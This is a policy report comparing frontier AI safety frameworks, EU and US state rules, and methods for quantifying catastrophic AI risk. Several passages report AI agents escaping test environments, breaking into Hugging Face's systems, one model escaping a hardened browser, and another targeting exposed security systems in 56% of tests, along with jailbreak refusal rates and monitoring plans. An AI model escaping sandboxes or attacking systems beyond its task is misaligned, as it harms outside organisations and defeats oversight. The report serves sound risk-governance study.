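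Anthropic described the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The purpose was to set a ceiling on risk, but the policy worked through safeguard standards, and Anthropic gave no probability that outsiders could use to judge whether a level of risk was acceptable. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) likewise described checking that its safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable levels" before any release.

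Even the safeguards proved hard to specify in advance. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the 2024 version replaced detailed lists of controls with standards that the controls had to meet. The 2024 version also dropped a sixfold safety margin between the models being tested and the next capability threshold, because the science of evaluation couldn't support such a precise figure. Staff had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold using all the evidence, rather than relying on tests fixed in advance.

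The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that screen questions and answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to make those filters more accurate.

That same month, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had made an exception only for insiders working for highly capable states. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters. This may well be right. But since Anthropic had never said how much risk was acceptable, outsiders couldn't check whether the weaker standard was still strong enough.

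### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In announcing version 3.0, it said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

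Anthropic had the same trouble with AI research. Its policy required an extra safety argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

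Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for later levels on its own. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but they had moved slowly. It could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it decided this would defeat their purpose.

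Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Its main argument for the change was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

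### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, because a developer should make a strong argument that attackers, even well-funded ones who try to steal the model, won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

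The industry recommendation is closer to a risk ceiling than the company's plan is, because it concerns how likely harm is. But it does not specify how large an increase would be significant.

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that finds weaknesses in Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

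Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the risk its models pose after safeguards and explains whether their benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little risk because other developers' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, must also approve the decision.

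Anthropic examines residual risk more directly than it did under its old policy, but it weighs that risk against benefits instead of comparing it with a limit. Yearly risks of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 could both pass if the company thought the benefits were large enough.

The policy still obliges Anthropic to delay development in some situations, which depend on its competitors. They involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross a threshold for automating AI research:

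| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' efforts to reduce risk, and delay as needed |
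| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a company to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its judgement. It also expects that it often won't know which situation it is in. Conditional promises can help rivals restrain each other only if each can see what the others are doing.

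Critics question how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. He concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if companies measure their risk relative to competitors, standards could weaken across the industry.

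Anthropic's argument is strongest for safeguards so expensive that the company could not compete if it alone adopted them. The argument is weaker for safeguards Anthropic could adopt and still compete, and any developer can use it to justify not adopting safeguards that its competitors lack. The old policy gave outsiders a simple test, because Anthropic had to stop if the required safeguards were missing. The new policy gives them more information about risk but fewer grounds for demanding that the company stop.

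### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to its threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would have without AI's help, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

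METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the judgement was close. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

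On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would have needed the next tier of safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause without them. Under the current policy, once a model crosses the threshold, heavily redacted Risk Reports must get outside review and the commitments about competitors apply. Anthropic's plans for this stage include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. But whether it must delay anything depends on its lead and its rivals' safeguards.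 In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause didn't come with a new rule, and on December 2 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

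### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. It doesn't deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses the remaining risk and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

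Under the framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AINews reported.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating under the framework for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking ability. Astra played no part in the break-in.

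OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new precautions, which included stronger barriers between the models and the internet. Automated monitors also had to watch Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

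On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. A model earns this rating in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

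In tests led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The rating required OpenAI to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking systems on its own. The company trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and in jailbreak tests it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left the surrounding security systems exposed to see whether the models would target them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

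OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and planned to release Astra. It would limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then open that work to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The decision shows that meeting a safeguard requirement can take a company time and money. It also shows that the strictness of the requirement depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak attempts, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. If attackers made five times as many attempts on Astra, about as many would get past this layer as with Sol, and each success would give them a more capable model. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including filters and monitors, so the real risk may be far lower than this suggests. But it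 didn't publish an estimate of the total risk or say how high it could go.

OpenAI also planned to widen access as its safeguards improved. It expected the first safeguards to block more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce interruptions. Wider access could be worthwhile, particularly if it helps defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. But a risk ceiling would have required OpenAI to show that total risk stayed within a limit as access grew.

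OpenAI's 2023 framework had a firmer rule, which allowed it to deploy only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI can now release a model whose underlying abilities are Critical if it judges the safeguards good enough. The two rules are hard to compare because the old one scored models with their safeguards and the new one rates their abilities without them. Astra might have scored much lower with its safeguards on.

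OpenAI was rewriting its approach while it prepared the release. In August, it promised to extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews extend safeguards to earlier in a model's life, when a limit on deployment would have no effect.

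### Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The safety case must show that the company has reduced the risks to a "manageable" level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale use by its own staff. OpenAI's approach is similar, but its standard is "sufficiently minimized" risk.

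Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, made the most detailed comparison of such policies. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company's score on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

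| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Copying each other's best practices could improve companies' governance the most and their risk analysis the least, because even the best risk analysis was weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

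Under the scoring criteria, a company should state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, so a company that deliberately chose safeguard requirements instead would lose marks. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgement. But a company could have earned credit for stating a clear tolerance in words, and the low scores show that few had done so. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the top score is for a policy that no longer applies.

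As of early December 2026, no company appears to have adopted a numerical risk ceiling. Stelling and colleagues found none among the twelve frameworks, and Anthropic's current policy doesn't contain one. The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". These are estimates of risk, not limits on it, and expressing them as percentages wouldn't change that.

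Some frameworks contain numerical limits, but on quantities other than overall risk. In August 2025, for example, xAI adopted "risk acceptance criteria" that required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in tests. This limits a safeguard's failure rate, so it doesn't cap the total number of dangerous answers.

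## What do the EU code and other AI laws require?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks from their most capable general-purpose models, but it does not specify how much risk is too much. In July 2025, the European Commission published a *Code of Practice* (2025) that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Signing does not give a company immunity, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

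Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the safety and security chapter. They worked for nine months, through several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's obligations on systemic risk. But they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, so the obligations may reach many more companies.

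### From a list of risks to a decision

A company that signs the safety and security chapter has to take five steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose. It must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It tests the model, gathers outside evidence and works through scenarios, then estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
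3. It places the model in a set of risk tiers that it has defined in its safety framework.
4. It judges whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or hold back the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Measure 3.4 of the EU code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of a risk, but the estimate may be qualitative. The code gives three examples: a score such as "moderate", a rating such as unlikely but high-impact, and a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Only the last produces a figure that could be compared with a numerical risk ceiling.

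Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and defined by what the model can do. A company may add risk estimates to the definition, but it doesn't have to. The imagined company could therefore estimate a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, define its tiers by how much the model helps amateur biologists, and use those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It would have to take its estimate into account, but it wouldn't have to compare the estimate with any limit.

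The tiers work much like the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks. The company outlines the safeguards each tier would need. At least one tier must lie above the model's present abilities, and the company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. This makes companies plan for more dangerous models before building them. Once a model reaches the top tier, the company can define another above it, so the top tier doesn't require the company to stop there.

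### Who decides what is acceptable?

Under the code, the company chooses how much risk to accept, but it must write its criteria down beforehand, explain how they apply and justify the claim that they keep risk acceptable. The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation, and a report on each model before release. The company can loosen its criteria later, but it must record how and why it changed them.

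The EU code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, which is more than most companies had volunteered. But it also requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", and Stelling and colleagues found that the state of the art on risk tolerance was poor. A company could therefore match its best competitors and still have no clear limit on risk.

The code also doesn't set the size of the safety margin, which has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for users who get around the safeguards. Suppose the imagined company had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If it thought its estimates might be five times too low, it could accept only an estimate below 1 in 50,000, and its release, with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000, would fail. If it allowed for an error of only 50%, the same release would pass. A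 company that signs the code faces the same difficulty that led Anthropic to drop its sixfold margin in 2024.

The code addresses growth in scale more than most company frameworks do. If the imagined model's users increase tenfold, its tier stays the same because its abilities haven't changed. But a company must repeat the full assessment if the reasons for its decision no longer hold. It must also review its framework at least once a year, considering how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months. The growth should prompt a new decision if the company accepted the risk partly because it expected few users, but might not if it relied on its filters alone. Even after a new assessment, a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 is unacceptable only if it fails the company's own criteria.

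The code also doesn't require anyone to add up the risk from different companies. A company has to judge the "overall" risk from a single model, so several developers could each accept their own risk without anyone having accepted the total.

The code's security rules are closer to an ordinary safeguard requirement. They list specific protections against the theft of model weights, and a company that departs from the list has to achieve the same objectives by other means. Under the one exemption, which is based on marginal risk, a company needs no security measures for a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a thief would gain little. But each time a developer publishes the weights of a stronger model, companies no longer have to protect any weaker ones, even though that level of ability is as dangerous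 as before.

### What the Commission can do

These obligations applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

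In principle, the Commission could use these powers to reject a company's justification for its chosen risk level if it found the justification too lax, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and following the code doesn't settle whether a company has complied. The Commission would need staff who can argue with a frontier developer about its own model. When the code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

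By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. These are its first known inquiries. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and therefore does not cover such tests. The code's commitments cover development as well as release, so a signatory may have promised more than the law can compel.

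### California and New York

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects its unreleased weights and decides whether to deploy a model. Each must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines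 what a company must write about, but the law sets no probability above which the company has to stop.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that published a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would be bound by it until it changed the framework, while a company that promised only to keep risk "acceptable" would have little to violate. The law therefore gives developers some reason to avoid precise limits, because more demanding voluntary promises bring more legal exposure.

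New York came closer to limiting risk itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill gave no number for this risk ceiling, so courts would have had to interpret what counted as unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

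| Rule | Does it limit risk? | Does it require safeguards? | Does it require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Only to the level each company sets and justifies | Yes, with a list for security and a free choice elsewhere | Mostly to the regulator |
| SB 53 | No | Only those the company has promised | Yes, to the public and the state |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, by banning "unreasonable" risk | Yes, but the company chose them | Yes |
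| RAISE Act as amended | No | Only those the company has promised | Yes, to the public and the state |

Disclosure can still reduce risk, because customers, investors and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company may not want to publish a weak one. But these laws don't allow either state to block a model just because it is too dangerous.

### Proposals for stronger American rules

By early December 2026, Congress had before it three bills that would give the federal government that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator within the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require a licence before each release. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would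 in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. A licensing system could use either kind of rule, since the regulator could refuse a licence because a required safeguard is missing or because the estimated risk is too high.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal with no named author that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would regulate AI through required safeguards. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels and set the protections required at each level. The agencies would include NIST (the US standards institute), the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health departments. Within six months, they would publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, after checking them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies,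 as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models and facilities during development.

Under the proposal, developers would no longer decide which models are dangerous or how much protection is enough. The EU code leaves both decisions largely to them, subject to review. Examiners on site would also notice a missing safeguard sooner than a regulator who reads reports. But a hazard level doesn't limit total risk. The proposal is modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, and these treat scale differently.

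A biosafety level depends mainly on the organism and the work that scientists do with it, so the total risk of a leak grows with the number of laboratories even if they all follow the rules. The nuclear categories depend partly on how much radioactive material a facility holds, so a site that accumulates enough of it moves into a stricter category. An AI scale built like the nuclear one could move a model to a higher level as the number of users or running copies grew. The proposal's principle that riskier models need stronger protections would fit either design.

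### The British committee's first gap

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation, but it isn't a regulator and can't insist on seeing a model before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of independent checks on safety claims and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

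The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide both which risks society should accept and which safeguards are necessary, whereas in the EU a company proposes its own criteria. The committee's approach has a good democratic argument behind it, because the people who would bear most of the harm have no vote in a company's safety committee. It would also make the other powers easier to use. An official who can halt a model but has no definition of acceptable risk must justify each halt from scratch, probably against a company that knows far more about the model.

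British regulators already work with such a definition for nuclear power. Besides thresholds, the committee proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights to redress, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm could apply even without an agreed threshold, but courts would then have to decide, after harm had occurred, how much prevention was enough.

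On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that the country needed a new conversation about AI, citing a letter from the AI Security Institute on companies' use of AI to build their next models. The committee's chair wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles. These were meant to guide policy, and a legal threshold would still need legislation.

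## Can the risk from a frontier model be estimated well enough to enforce a ceiling?

If Parliament wrote a risk threshold into law, a regulator would have to determine whether a model exceeded it. Analysts build a risk estimate from parts, much as aircraft engineers do with fault trees. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach used at SaferAI, which multiplies three quantities: how often someone or something starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm if it does.

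Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. They split each scenario into steps and estimate the risk without AI, mostly from past incidents. Then they choose indicators of what AI adds, usually scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and ask experts how a given score would change each step. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each step's range and multiplies the values to produce a spread of possible totals.

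Each source of evidence has gaps. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records often don't show whether AI played a part. Experts can fill these gaps, but they struggle to make informed judgements without some data to start from.

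### How modest uncertainties multiply

The imagined company's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year could come from five steps. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the true value of each is within a factor of three of its best guess:

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year to cause mass deaths with the model's help | 10 | 3.3 to 30 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
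| Chance that the model's help makes up for the attacker's lack of skill | 1% | 0.33% to 3% |
| Chance that nobody stops the attacker in time | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
| Chance that the attack kills a thousand people or more | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |

Multiplying the best guesses for each step gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. If every step were at the bottom of its range, the risk would be about 1 in 4.9 million, and if every step were at the top, it would be about 1 in 82. These two extremes differ by a factor of about 60,000.

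Independent errors would partly cancel. For *n* steps, each uncertain by a factor of *k* either way, the total is uncertain by a factor of about

*k* raised to the power √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two steps, on a logarithmic scale. With no correlation, the factor is about 12, and the 90% range runs from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 1,700. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 70, and the range runs from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 280. Some correlation is likely, because a model that is more capable than its tests suggest would probably help an attacker at several steps. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models nonetheless assume independence. Estimating the correlations is laborious, since five steps have 10 pairs and ten steps have 45.

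The imagined regulator's ceiling was 1 in 10,000. The company's best estimate, the median, is 1 in 20,000, but even if the errors are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true risk is over the limit. The average of the possible values is about 1 in 6,600, which is over the limit because a few very high values raise it. A law that sets a ceiling therefore has to specify whether it applies to the median, the average or an upper bound.

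The regulator would need a best estimate below about 1 in 117,000 to be 95% confident that a model complied, and one above about 1 in 860 to be equally confident that it didn't. The estimate for the imagined release falls between those figures both before and after its users increase tenfold, so the regulator can't tell from the estimate alone whether it complies at either time. The regulator can be much more confident that this growth made the risk about ten times higher, whatever the initial risk was.

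### Estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime

Cybersecurity has more data than other areas of severe AI risk, and most attempts to quantify risk began there. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company succeeds at one step, creating and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI. The researchers picked five puzzles from the hacking benchmark Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

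The experts' answers implied a 30 to 35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40 to 65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Because the steps are multiplied together to get the total risk, the second range would raise that total by 60% to 160% if nothing else changed.

Much of that spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought real attacks are much messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Testing the model on more puzzles would not have resolved this, because the groups disagreed about what a score meant. The panel was also small, with only seven of the 20 invited experts answering every question, and the researchers discarded two sets of answers because those experts had misunderstood what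 was being asked.

SaferAI then built nine complete models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable organisations. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine of the 43 experts approached worked through one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion.

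That was too much work to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

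The AI of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which removed high values that had raised the average. A regulator who took that result at face value might have concluded that AI made some attacks less dangerous.

Uncertainty also grew with capability, because the human experts found it harder to judge abilities that no model yet had. Estimates may therefore be least reliable for the models that most need a ceiling. The experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. For some, the width of their ranges had almost no relationship to how far their estimates were from the group's average, though one would expect ranges to widen with that distance.

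A regulator could not compare these totals with a ceiling even if they were precise. The nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out how defenders would respond. A ceiling applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, so the comparison would also require an estimate of how well the safeguards work. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they thought the results could help defenders set priorities.

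### Bands, networks and a common unit

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies a method that nuclear engineers use to trace how a series of failures could damage a reactor core. Assessors examine an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and work backwards from harms to the features that would enable them. They then place each risk in bands of likelihood and severity, rather than giving exact probabilities, and record their assumptions.

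This approach involves a wider search for hazards than using nine chosen scenarios, but SaferAI's methodology paper warns that assessors may face an overwhelming number of possibilities. Bands show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. If each band covered one order of magnitude, the imagined company's 90% range would overlap three bands, even with independent errors. A ceiling at the edge of a band would be no easier to enforce than one at an exact figure.

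*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each factor depends on others. A network can represent links between the steps of an attack, and analysts can update it when a new test result arrives. But experts have to supply the probabilities, and a single factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 of them unless the analysts simplify it.

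*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to convert companies' differing capability thresholds into a common unit, expected extra harm per year. It adjusts for how a developer releases a model, so a version limited to trusted users counts for less than one open to the public, and downloadable weights can count for more. The estimate therefore includes part of a model's scale.

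The researchers started from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a model increased cybercrime by 1%, the extra harm would be $1 billion at the bottom of the interval and $10 billion at the top. Nobody could detect a 1% change in a total that uncertain, so a regulator couldn't use crime figures to check compliance. Most of the other inputs were the researchers' own illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

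Rough models can still be useful for choosing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of total damage and yet show that the same measure would reduce it most.

### Trials and forecasts in biology

Experiments can replace some guesses with data. Active Site, a non-profit, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The organisers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

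These percentages represent about four and five people. Those counts give a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped, but it can't rule out that they nearly tripled novices' chances. It also can't show what the much more capable models of late 2026 would do.

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and virologists were furthest off. This is only one trial, but it gives some reason to doubt that specialists are the best people to estimate the probabilities in a risk model.

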